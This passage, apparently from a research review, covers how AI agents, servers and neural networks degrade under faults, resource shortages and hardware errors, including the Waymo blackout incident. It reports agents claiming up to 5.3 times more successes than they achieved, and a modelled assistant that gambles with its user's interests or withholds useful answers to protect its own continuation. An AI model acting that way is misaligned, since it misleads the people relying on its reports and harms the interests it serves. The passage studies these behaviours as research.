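| Distorted layout | Elements moved, rotated or changed size | 46% |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupted the task | 43% |
| New click rule, announced | Some buttons needed a double click, and the page said so | 31% |
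| New click rule, unannounced | The same buttons needed a double click, without notice | 26% |

Random failures did much less damage than the new click rule, probably because repeating the action usually fixes them. With a failure probability of 0.35, an action takes about 1.5 attempts on average. But repeating a single click never works on a button that needs a double click. Similarly, retrying can get an agent past a transient tool fault but not a permanent one.

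Human testers passed every checkpoint under all conditions, and the unannounced rule raised their average number of steps only from 7.0 to 7.7. The agents' average rose from 62 to 91, out of a limit of 100 per run. Many agents therefore probably ran out of steps while repeating actions that no longer worked, so resource starvation caused part of the damage.

Agents were also bad at detecting these failures. Under the new click rules, they reported up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

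The ranking in the table applies only to the levels of interference that Bai and colleagues chose. A much higher failure rate could do more damage than the new click rule.

### The missing performance curves

Most of these studies test a single level of stress, so their results don't show how performance changes as stress increases. Iannillo and colleagues used one mix of faults, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* used one fault per trial, and Bai and colleagues used one setting for each kind of interference.

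A smaller experiment by Chen and colleagues does show how performance varies with the fault rate. They tested Qwen3-4B on 402 retail tasks at four fault rates. They also tested a version trained on simulated faults and given notes about alternative tools and past recoveries. The fault-free scores come from separate runs.

| Chance of a fault per call | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
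| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 53% | 49% | 35% | 22% |
| Qwen3-4B with training and notes | 64% | 62% | 61% | 56% | 44% |

The original model shows early decline, losing 11 points at the lowest fault rate. Its scores roughly follow

$$64\% \times (1-p)^{2.5},$$

where $p$ is the chance of a fault. It performs as if two or three calls in each task had to be free of faults. The formula predicts 18% at the highest rate, slightly below the measured 22%. The limit of five faults per task may explain the difference, since it makes the highest rate milder than it appears.

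With training and notes, the model stays close to its normal performance up to a fault rate of 10%, which suggests that it has a reserve. If failure means completing less than 50% of tasks, training and notes raise the fault rate at which the model fails from about 9% to about 30%, based on interpolation between the measured points. Neither version fell to 10% of its unstressed performance, so the width of the fall is unknown.

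### Do agents fail suddenly within a run?

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) examines how failures develop over time in recorded runs of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix bugs in software projects. It classes 1,292 of 1,329 failures (97%) as sudden, meaning that they developed quickly within a single run. It does not test how performance changes as stress rises.

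The figure also depends heavily on how they represented a run. They gave each message a short label, such as "search", "edit" or "submit", and treated the latest label as the agent's current state. From the recorded runs, they built a map of which states can follow each other. They then measured how well the map could reproduce a run:

$$\text{replay fitness}=\frac{k}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in the run and $k$ is the number of steps the map can reproduce. A gradual failure would appear as a progressive decline in fitness, and a sudden one as an abrupt change of state.

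But fitness was close to 1 for almost all runs, which left little room for it to show a gradual decline, and it predicted success no better than chance. The labels also don't record the quality of the work. An agent whose edits slowly get worse stays in the "edit" state, so its decline is invisible until it does something else. A coding scheme that tracked how many tests the program passed after each edit might class many of the same failures as gradual.

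The trouble in these runs often seems to start early, as failed and successful runs began to differ in their mix of states after about 9% of their length. Cho and colleagues also found two main groups of failures. In 44% of failures, the agent got stuck in a long loop of edits and the run lasted about 99 steps. In the other 56%, it stopped after about 29 steps, usually by submitting a fix that didn't work.

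Predictions of failure based on the first half of a run were almost as good as those based on the whole run, scoring 0.72 and 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An operator may therefore have time to intervene before the run ends.

### Do more capable models degrade more gracefully?

More capable models seem to cope better with brief faults that produce an error message. The evidence that they cope better is much weaker when tools stay broken, interaction rules change or wrong values arrive without warning.

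The broadest comparison, by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, covers 15 models dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. Over that period, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. Besides fault handling, the reliability score covers how consistent agents are between runs and how well they predict their own success, so slow progress on it doesn't mean that newer models handle faults badly.

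The models scored near the maximum under injected faults, and most did about as well when the researchers changed the names and formats in the tools' interfaces. Many models had more trouble with reworded user instructions than with these technical problems. Larger models were generally more robust but often less consistent between runs, possibly because they know more ways to attempt a task.

In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B lost almost half of its performance at the same fault rate, 0.2. Qwen3-4B is much smaller than the leading models in the Princeton study, but the experiment also used different tasks and included quiet faults, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

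The results for larger Qwen3 models are more informative, though mixed. On a set of 473 retail tasks, the versions with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters kept 63%, 70% and 81% of their fault-free scores. On function-calling tasks, the larger models kept less of their scores: 56%, 48% and 44%, in the same order. The largest model still completed the most function-calling tasks under stress, 26% compared with 14.5% for the smallest of the three, because it started from a much higher score. A user who needs the work done would therefore choose the largest model for both kinds of task.

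Factors other than size also matter. On those retail tasks, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5 had similar scores without faults (72.7% and 71.0%), but with faults GLM-4.7 kept 60% of its score and MiniMax-M2.5 kept 86%.

When tools stayed broken, Iannillo and colleagues found no sign that the larger gpt-oss model retained more of its performance than the smaller one. The estimated difference in the share retained was close to zero, but too uncertain to rule out a substantial advantage for either model. With faults, the larger model finished 91.1% of its runs and the smaller one 95.6%, though the larger model's finished answers scored slightly higher. The two models belong to the same family and scored similarly without faults, so this is a narrow test of whether more capable models handle faults better.

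Performance on clean websites also did not reliably predict how well models coped with the unannounced click rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest score on clean websites in the study by Bai and colleagues but kept 56% of it under the rule, more than any other model. GPT-5.2 scored higher on clean websites but kept only 42% of its score.

Extra reasoning did not help agents notice faults either. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* compared reasoning and standard versions of models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The reasoning versions treated faulty results as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but recovered about as often as the standard versions. The difference in noticing was clearest for Qwen, and three pairs of models are too few to show that reasoning generally has this effect.

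## Resource starvation: too little compute, memory, time or budget

Interference can cause a shortage, as it probably did for the web agents that used up their steps on repeated clicks. Shortages often do little visible damage until demand approaches the system's capacity, and then they do a lot.

### Why queues fail suddenly

Suppose requests reach a server at random and the server handles them one at a time, with some taking longer than others. Let $r$ be the share of its capacity in use. In the standard model of such a queue, which Bush and colleagues use for a network router, the chance of finding $n$ requests in the system is $(1-r)r^n$. The average number of requests waiting or in service is therefore

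$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} n(1-r)r^n=\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

The table applies this to a server that can complete ten requests a second.

| Capacity in use | Average number in the system | Average time per request | Answered within 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 s | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 4 | 0.5 s | 98% |
| 90% | 9 | 1 s | 86% |
| 95% | 19 | 2 s | 63% |
| 99% | 99 | 10 s | 18% |

If users give up after two seconds, the last column is the performance curve, and it shows that the system is robust but fails suddenly. The score falls from 90% to 10% as load rises from about 88% to 99.5%. A tester who counted only completed requests would see no problem at any of these loads, because the server eventually completes them all.

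Losing capacity raises a server's load just as gaining users does. A server at 45% load that loses half its capacity is at 90%, and the average number of requests in the system rises from 0.8 to 9. If it then loses a tenth of its remaining capacity, it reaches 100%, and the queue no longer settles at any average length.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

This simple queue recovers from a burst of requests because the server works through the backlog once the burst ends. Retries can make an overload outlast its cause. *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, describes a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference cuts its capacity to 600, so requests time out, clients send them again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the capacity returns to 1,000, the load is still 1,400, so the overload continues.

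Engineers call this a metastable failure, a form of hysteresis. Huang and colleagues say such failures caused four of 15 major outages in a decade at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that completes ten requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. After a 200-second spike in traffic, the queue was still full 600 seconds later. A queue of 100 requests takes about ten seconds to clear, one second longer than the clients wait, so the server spends its time on answers that nobody is waiting for while the clients resend their requests. Without retries, the same queue would drain in about 200 seconds. Reducing traffic to eight requests a second also let the server recover quickly.

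A server can stay overloaded even when its normal load is well below its capacity. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that could complete ten requests a second but normally received only five. Clients timed out after five seconds and retried up to five times. If every request times out, $k$ retries raise a load of $\lambda$ to $\lambda(1+k)$, which here is 30 requests a second. Overload can sustain itself only if this figure exceeds the server's capacity.

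In a simulation, a server that could queue 150 requests did not recover during the 30 minutes that followed a ten-minute surge. With a limit of 35, it recovered. A full queue of 35 takes about 3.5 seconds to clear, so clients get their answers before they give up, whereas one of 150 takes 15 seconds. A longer queue absorbs more of a short burst, but it also lets waiting times grow past the point where clients start to retry.

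The order in which a server handles requests also matters. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that could handle 35 requests per time step and received 30, with clients retrying every four steps. It recovered from a small surge but not from a large one. Lengthening the interval between successive retries eliminated the failure, and they argue that serving original requests before retries can eliminate it without the added delay. Neither change adds capacity, so a lack of capacity was not the only cause of the failure.

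AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in October 2025. A software defect deleted the network address of a database service. One system that depended on the service has to check in regularly with AWS's physical servers. Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m., and this system then tried to re-establish contact with all the servers. There were so many that the attempts timed out, and each timeout added more work to the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. They throttled incoming work and began restarting machines at 4:14, and the system recovered by 5:28, three hours after the address was restored.

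*Falling off the cliff*, by Coady, Cox and colleagues, points out that people can cause the same trouble in telephone networks after emergencies by hanging up and redialling. Agents could cause it in the tools they share if they keep repeating failed calls.

### Reasoning cut short

A limit on reasoning tokens can cut off a model's reasoning before it reaches an answer. The model then returns nothing or has to answer from unfinished work. Accuracy on each task therefore tends to drop sharply once the limit falls below the number of tokens its solution needs. How gradually accuracy falls across a whole test depends on how much that number varies between tasks.

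Suppose the tasks in a test need between 500 and 8,000 tokens, spread evenly over the four doublings in that range. Each time the token limit is halved from 8,000, the model fails another quarter of the tasks, which looks like graceful degradation. If every task instead needs about 4,000 tokens, a limit of 5,000 has no effect, but the model fails every task at a limit of 3,000.

The experiments by Li and colleagues are consistent with this, since tasks that require long reasoning failed most often. For some tasks, simple arithmetic shows where a model will fail. In the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, for example, the list of moves for the 13-disc Tower of Hanoi exceeded the models' output limit.

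A model told in advance that it has 3,000 tokens can choose a shorter method or leave room for an answer, while one cut off without warning may lose a nearly finished solution. A test that imposes the limit without telling the model measures only how it performs when cut off unexpectedly.

### Lower numerical precision

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and often time. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. With $b$ bits, each weight can take only one of $2^b$ values. The table is for weights between −1 and 1, with evenly spaced permitted values.

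| Bits per weight | Permitted values | Largest rounding error | Memory for 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.004 | 70 GB |
| 4 | 16 | 0.07 | 35 GB |
| 3 | 8 | 0.14 | 26 GB |
| 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 18 GB |

Each bit removed from a model's weights saves the same amount of memory but roughly doubles the rounding error. As bits are removed, performance therefore tends to stay flat and then fall steeply. On an evenly spaced scale from -1 to 1, a weight of 0.1 rounds to 0.07 at 4 bits, which is still a fair approximation, but to 0.33 at 2 bits.

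Practical quantization methods do better than this by choosing a separate range for each small group of weights. Language models commonly run at 8 or 4 bits with modest losses, while 2 bits usually requires special methods or further training. The precision at which a model fails therefore depends on both the model and the quantization method.

The effect of rounding also depends on the length of the task. If rounding lowers a model's accuracy per step from 99.5% to 99%, a test of single-step questions will barely show the loss, but the completion rate on 100-step tasks will drop from 61% to 37%.

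### Less stored context

As a model generates text, it stores a set of numbers for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This key–value cache grows with the context. In a 70-billion-weight model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, the cache for a 128,000-token context takes up about 42 gigabytes, more than the weights do at 4 bits each.

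An operator can shrink a model's stored context by rounding its numbers, dropping some tokens or replacing old text with a summary. Rounding makes every stored value slightly less precise. Dropping tokens removes some facts completely and leaves others intact, so the model can answer questions about the surviving facts as easily as before but can only guess at the missing ones.

Tasks that combine many facts degrade most, for the same reason that tasks with many tool calls do. If each fact independently has a 95% chance of surviving compression, a task that needs ten of them remains possible only 60% of the time. Testing one fact at a time would show little change.

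Mittal's experiment with compressed contexts and Zhang and colleagues' experiment with rewritten notes both found this kind of damage. Neither varied the degree of compression in fine steps, so they show that compression does harm but not at what level any sharp drop in performance would occur.

A computer that runs out of working memory can also fail by thrashing, which Coady and colleagues describe as spending most of its time moving data to and from disk instead of making progress. Running slightly more programs at once can trigger it. An AI server has a similar problem if its users' stored contexts outgrow its memory, because it must either delay some requests or discard contexts and recompute them later.

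### Do rules fail before skills?

A model could lose its ability to follow rules or refuse harmful requests before it loses its skill at a task, and a task score would not reveal this.

Compressing an agent's context can remove rules it still needs. Suppose a context of 100,000 tokens includes a 20-token rule against giving out customers' addresses. A method that keeps the tokens the model has recently used most may drop the rule if the recent work didn't involve addresses. The agent then works normally until somebody asks for one. Context compression is less likely to affect refusals learned in training, which depend mainly on the weights, but quantization changes the weights and could still affect them.

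These arguments make the risk plausible, but they don't establish how often rules fail before tasks do, and the order may differ between models and methods. A tester can check the order by measuring task completion and rule compliance as the same shortage worsens, then comparing the points at which they fail. The test should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model too damaged to answer anything coherently may also produce no harmful answers.

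In any case, passing a safety test at full precision and with the full context doesn't establish that the compressed version would pass.

### How agents spend their budgets

An agent can fail to follow an instruction to stay within a budget even when it still has the skill to do the work. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents three repetitive jobs, such as judging how well products matched search queries. Each job had 2.6 to 5.6 million items, far too many for the agent's model to process one by one, so the agent had to build something that needed less compute, such as a small specialised model, within ten hours and 5 million tokens. It could check how much time and how many tokens remained at any point, and its instructions said that the run would end when either limit was reached.

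Ten models attempted each job twice, making 60 runs. In 21 of them, the agent used up its token budget and the surrounding software stopped it. Eight of those 21 runs, including four by GPT-5.6 Sol, ended without the required output file. In one GPT-5.6 Sol run, the model's reasoning summary included a note about monitoring the budget. It then started a script that labelled thousands of examples with separate calls to the model, and it ran out of tokens soon afterwards.

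The researchers repeated all 21 runs without the cut-off, though the instructions still stated the budget. Some results improved greatly. On a job that involved detecting AI-written text, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1, Opus 5's average over two runs rose from 0.713 to 0.929. The original average probably combined one run at about 0.93 with one that delivered nothing and scored 0.5. If so, Opus 5 already had the skill, and the failed run lowered its average.

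Other results barely changed. On the search-query job, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only about half as high as when it judged items individually. Of all 60 runs, 48 originally scored clearly below what the same model could do item by item, and replacing the 21 runs reduced this only to 47. Some of the individual gains may also be luck, since runs that go badly tend to look better on a second attempt.

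Agents also failed with most of their budget unused. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the input file with a tool that showed only the first 49 lines and displayed a warning that there were more. The agent concluded that the job had 49 items, answered those and stopped, with almost 4.95 million tokens left.

For comparison, a fixed script used the same budget of 5 million tokens to label random examples, then trained two small models on them. The better model beat the agent in 31 of the 60 runs. Since the script had the same budget, many agents' weak results came from how they used their tokens.

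Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, saw similar problems when an agent did AI research. They took five papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked an agent running on GPT-5 to find a method that beat the earlier ones. The agent had 12 to 24 hours and $10 to $20 for each task. It beat the earlier methods in only one of 15 runs, although in that run it also beat the paper's own method.

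Performance levelled off after about nine hours, so lack of time probably did not limit the agent for much of the remaining period. Garikaparthi and colleagues list impatience, poor management of time and resources, and overconfidence in weak ideas among the causes of failure. GPT-5 is well behind current models, so the figures are weak evidence of how today's agents would score.

Both experiments used a fixed budget for each task, so neither shows how performance changes with budget. Varying the budget would show the level at which agents fail and whether the budget limits them at all, since if doubling it doesn't help, something else is limiting the agent.

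### Taking risks when resources run low

A shortage can also change what an agent tries to do. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model an agent that has to stop when its budget reaches zero. Good outcomes add to the budget and bad ones reduce it, as profits and losses do for a trader. The agent can't lose more than it has, so with a budget of $b$ it experiences an outcome worth $R$ as

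$$\tilde{R}=\max(-b,R).$$

Their main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. A satisfied user adds 10 points, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. If patience runs out, the conversation ends. The assistant can reply in three ways. The last two columns give the average value of each reply, first counting all losses and then as it affects an assistant with 10 points of patience left.

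| Reply | Possible outcomes | Full value | Value to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% +10, 10% −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% +10, 5% −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user. But if this is the last round, the assistant chooses the very detailed one, because a 100-point loss can take away only the 10 points it has left. In this example, it makes the same choice whenever patience is below 50 points.

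With many rounds left, scarcity has the opposite effect. If the rest of the conversation is worth 500 points to the assistant, a 5% chance of ending it now means an average loss of 25 points, much more than the detailed answer gains. An assistant with little patience left therefore prefers to ask for more detail, which cannot end the conversation. In the optimal strategies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, the risky choice disappeared somewhere between horizons of 100 and 200 rounds. With a large enough budget, the agent picks the action with the best average outcome.

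The agent's principal, the person it works for, can lose in both cases. Near the end, the agent takes gambles whose losses the principal may have to bear, as when a trading agent stops at bankruptcy and its owner is left with the debts. Earlier, the agent may give up useful work to protect its own future, by asking for more detail, which is worth 1 point to the user, instead of giving the moderate answer, which is worth 7.

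Larger penalties don't prevent the gamble, because an assistant that can lose only 10 points is unaffected when the worst outcome changes from −100 to −1,000. The principal can instead raise the reward for a neutral outcome above 9, so that asking for more detail becomes the better choice in the last round. This works because asking for more detail never leads to the worst outcome. If every available action shared some of its possible outcomes with the harmful one, the principal might be unable to rule out the harm by changing rewards. When the agent is too short-sighted, another remedy is to have it plan over a longer horizon.

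The model assumes a perfectly rational agent that knows all the probabilities, so it shows which behaviour is optimal under scarcity, not how language models actually behave. Jarne Ornia and colleagues think reasoning models already behave similarly. Their model also fits a trader's capital, which grows with success, better than a token budget, which shrinks whether or not the work goes well. GPT-5.6 Sol's expensive labelling script is therefore weak evidence of deliberate gambling, and careless budgeting explains it just as well.

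### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed replies while cars stood in already crowded streets.

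The timeline that Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator suggests that its service was robust at first and then failed suddenly. Some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. By about 5:55 p.m. Waymo had suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, since heavy traffic and other drivers also caused some.

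Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one for every 43 cars, which is enough only if few cars need help at once.

Some invented figures show how quickly spare capacity can disappear. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can handle 140 requests a minute. If each of the 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour, the assistants are busy 36% of the time. If 829 of the cars then start asking every eight minutes, demand reaches 100% of capacity, even if the other cars ask no more often than before. Coady and colleagues describe sharing a resource this way as a gamble that demand will be uncorrelated, but the power cut gave hundreds of cars the same reason to ask for help.

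Delays may also have made the situation worse by adding to congestion. A post at Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one could require moving another first. Waymo took its cars off the road, so it is unclear whether the jam would have outlasted the power cut, as a retry storm outlasts its trigger.

Human help was short elsewhere too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city emergency staff called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and that people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure probably counts stops instead of cars, because Waymo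 had only 829 cars in the area.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Tests of a single car at a dark signal would probably have missed the problem, because a single car's confirmation request gets a prompt reply. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages.

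Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information, so they make fewer requests.

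## Damage inside the network: faults, noise and self-repair

Faults can also occur inside the network. Radiation, ageing chips and low supply voltages flip bits in a computer's memory, and analog hardware adds small errors to every calculation. Researchers also remove parts of a network to find out what those parts do. Networks often still work well after such damage, but changing a single number in a network sometimes ruins it.

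### Why spreading information helps

A distributed representation can soften the effect of damage because each unit contributes only a small part of the result. Suppose 100 units each add 1 point to the score of the right answer. Losing any five of them lowers the score only from 100 to 95. Noise also does little harm if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel. If each unit's contribution is typically off by 0.5, the total is typically off by $0.5\sqrt{100}=5$ points, instead of the 50 it would be off by if all the errors were in the same direction. A network's midpoint noise level depends partly on how well its errors cancel.

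In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg added random numbers to all the weights of NETtalk, a network that had learned to pronounce English text. Small changes had little effect, and performance declined gradually as the changes grew. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged a network that linked written words to their meanings. The damaged network often confused a word with one of similar meaning or spelling, as some people with brain injuries do when they read aloud.

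These benefits depend on how evenly a network spreads its information. Suppose one unit supplies 60 of the 100 points and the other 99 units share the remaining 40. If five random units fail, the average loss is still 5 points, so a curve of the average score would look the same as for a network that spreads its information evenly. But this network loses only about 2 points 95% of the time and about 62 points the other 5%.

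### Dropout and the NeuroComp claim

Dropout is a training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, so the network can't come to depend on any one of them. In *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, Senysh and Bychkov (2025) claim that a network trained this way degrades gracefully when neurons fail. In their NeuroComp project, each neuron runs on its own $2 to $5 microcontroller, so a dead chip removes exactly one neuron.

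The test network was tiny, with ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and one output. It learned to predict a number from synthetic data. The table gives its mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Hidden neurons lost, of 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 0.0142 | 0.0148 | 0.0156 | 0.0168 | 0.0185 | 0.0211 | 0.0267 | 0.0398 |
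| Without dropout | 0.0128 | – | – | 0.0312 | – | 0.0687 | – | – |

With five neurons missing, the network trained with dropout had less than a third of the error of the network trained without it, but its error was 11% higher when no neurons were missing.

But the decline accelerates. The first lost neuron adds 0.0006 to the error and the seventh adds 0.0131, almost as much as the intact network's error. Senysh and Bychkov stopped at seven, by which point they considered the predictions unusable. They conclude that losing four to seven neurons raises the error by 10% to 30%, but their table shows increases of 30% to 180%.

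The paper states its general claim as a theorem but doesn't prove it. It also argues that a network should cope until 15% to 20% of a layer fails, because training rarely includes larger losses. But larger losses are common in training with dropout. When dropout silences each of ten neurons half the time, it silences one or two of them in about 5% of training steps and three to five in about 57%. The error more likely rises because of scaling. Standard dropout adjusts the strength of the units so that their total stays about right, but nobody makes that adjustment when a chip fails.

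The experiment therefore supports only the narrower claim that dropout made one small network more tolerant of missing neurons. Dropout sets some neurons' outputs to zero during training, which is the same fault a dead neuron produces. A corrupted weight can instead make a neuron output a huge wrong number.

### Why one bit can matter so much

Language models often store each number in 16 bits. In the float16 format, one bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent that sets the number's rough size, and ten hold a fraction that sets its finer digits. The effect of flipping a bit depends on which bit it is.

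| Bit that flips | 0.2 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.2001 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.14 |
| Sign bit | −0.2 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.4 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 13,100 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit here multiplies the number by 65,536, far too much for 99 healthy units to average out. In the 32-bit format, the factor is about $3.4\times10^{38}$. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced one wrong output to a flip that turned a value of about 0.2 into $6.8\times10^{37}$.

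The effect of a bit flip also depends on the stored value, as Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) showed on image networks in *TreeFI*. In float16, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 3 into almost zero, which is no worse than losing a unit. The same flip turns 1.5 into the code for "not a number", which can spread through every later calculation.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected one random bit flip per run into three language models with about 4 to 9 billion weights. Across 13 sets of tasks, the models' average accuracy fell by at most 5 percentage points, but the effect depended heavily on which bit flipped. On one set of yes-or-no questions, Phi-3.5-mini scored 84.0% without faults, 62.8% when the flip hit the highest exponent bit, and at least 80% when it hit any other bit.

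One random flip in 16 hits that bit. If flips in the other bits were harmless, the average loss would be $21.2/16$, or 1.3 points, which is what Huang and colleagues measured for random flips at the same stage of processing. Nearly all of the average damage may therefore come from a single bit position. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) found a similar pattern during the training of a small language model, where only flips in exponent bits had measurable effects.

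Models recovered best when they stored numbers as low-precision integers, since a flipped bit can change such a number by at most about half its range. They recovered worst with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that has eight exponent bits instead of five. Quantization can make a model more tolerant of flipped bits, although the model loses some accuracy in normal conditions.

### Performance as the fault rate rises

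In *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of two small image classifiers at increasing rates of bit flips. Accuracy fell, then levelled off at 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten categories. Training with simulated faults let the larger classifier withstand three times as many flips for a 1% loss of accuracy. However, the researchers had to assume that hardware protected the 32-bit numbers, because flips in those made training unstable.

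Chai and colleagues injected one to eight faults into the instructions of a graphics chip while it ran six small language models. A single fault made 21.7% of runs crash or produce a different output. If every fault independently had that chance, eight faults would disrupt

$$1-(1-0.217)^8\approx 86\%$$

of runs, and the measured figure was 85.6%. These models show no sign of a reserve that absorbs the first few faults and then runs out. The eighth fault seems to be about as dangerous as the first. With many faults, crashes were the dominant problem, and an operator can at least notice a crash.

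Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper change in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*. They varied the bit error rate, the share of all bits that flip, from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-4}$. On competition maths problems, the corrupted answers got worse in stages: at low rates the models wrote fluent text with faulty reasoning, at higher rates they also mixed languages or stopped early, and finally they produced gibberish. On programming tasks, most corrupted answers were still coherent at a rate of $10^{-9}$, but above that rate all of them were gibberish.

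At an error rate of $10^{-9}$, about 112 of the 112 billion bits in a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights flip, including about seven of the highest exponent bits. At a tenth of that rate, the expected number of flips in the highest exponent bits is 0.7. The abrupt change therefore comes roughly at the rate where a few weights are almost certain to become enormous. If that is the cause, larger models should fail at lower error rates because they have more bits that can flip.

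Wen and colleagues attribute the contrast between maths and code to the strict syntax of programs, but they used different models for the two tasks, which may account for some of the difference. They also describe the kinds of wrong answer at each rate, not how accuracy changes with the rate.

Other language models fail at very different error rates. In *SANAI* (2026), unprotected models scored no better than chance at every error rate above zero, so they fail somewhere below the lowest nonzero rate tested, and whether they do so gradually or suddenly is unknown. By contrast, *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes severe failures as rare for OPT-125M, a small model with 8-bit weights, at a rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, or roughly 200,000 flipped bits. The researchers replayed the flips from some of the failed trials one at a time and found single bits that could cause the collapse on their own.

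### A few critical weights

A fault can do serious damage even if it only sets one weight to zero. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed one of the roughly 7 billion weights in Llama-7B. The model's average score on seven sets of tasks fell from 70% to 35%, and it could no longer write coherent text. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights instead lowered the average by only one percentage point.

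This "super weight" sits in an early layer and helps create one exceptionally large internal value, which persists through the rest of the network. Without the weight, that value shrinks by 75%, and common words such as "the" become too likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9%. Restoring the value without the weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

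Not every model has a known weight of this kind. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) reproduced the collapse in five models using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In five others, removing the largest weights had no measurable effect. But searching by size could have missed the critical weights, since the super weight in Llama-7B isn't its largest.

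The replication also shows how much the choice of test affects the apparent severity of the damage. In OLMo-7B, the damage raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 4,400. But accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73% to 61%, because picking the most likely of four answers takes much less skill than writing one.

Small groups of neurons can be critical too. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin et al., 2026) reports that silencing 3 to 10 chosen neurons destroys a model's language ability. As these neurons were silenced one after another, performance stayed near normal and then collapsed. The model therefore seems robust to losing some of its critical neurons before it suddenly fails, but it is extremely brittle when the damage is measured as a share of the whole network.

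Random damage would rarely disable such a group. If a model breaks only when five particular neurons are all gone, randomly removing 10% of its neurons removes all five about once in 100,000 trials. Testing with random faults can therefore make a network look much safer than it is against an attacker who knows which neurons to disable.

### Self-repair, step by step

Removing a part of a language model often does less harm than you would expect from that part's normal contribution, because later parts offset some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

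The layers of a language model add their outputs to a running total, from which the model computes a score for each possible next token. An attention head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel within a layer. A test of one head goes like this:

1. Researchers run the model normally and calculate how much the head adds directly to the score of the correct token, say 0.5.
2. They run it again on the same text, but replace the head's output with its output on an unrelated text.
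3. If all later parts behaved as before, the score would fall by about 0.5.
4. The score falls by only 0.2. The remaining 0.3 is the self-repair.

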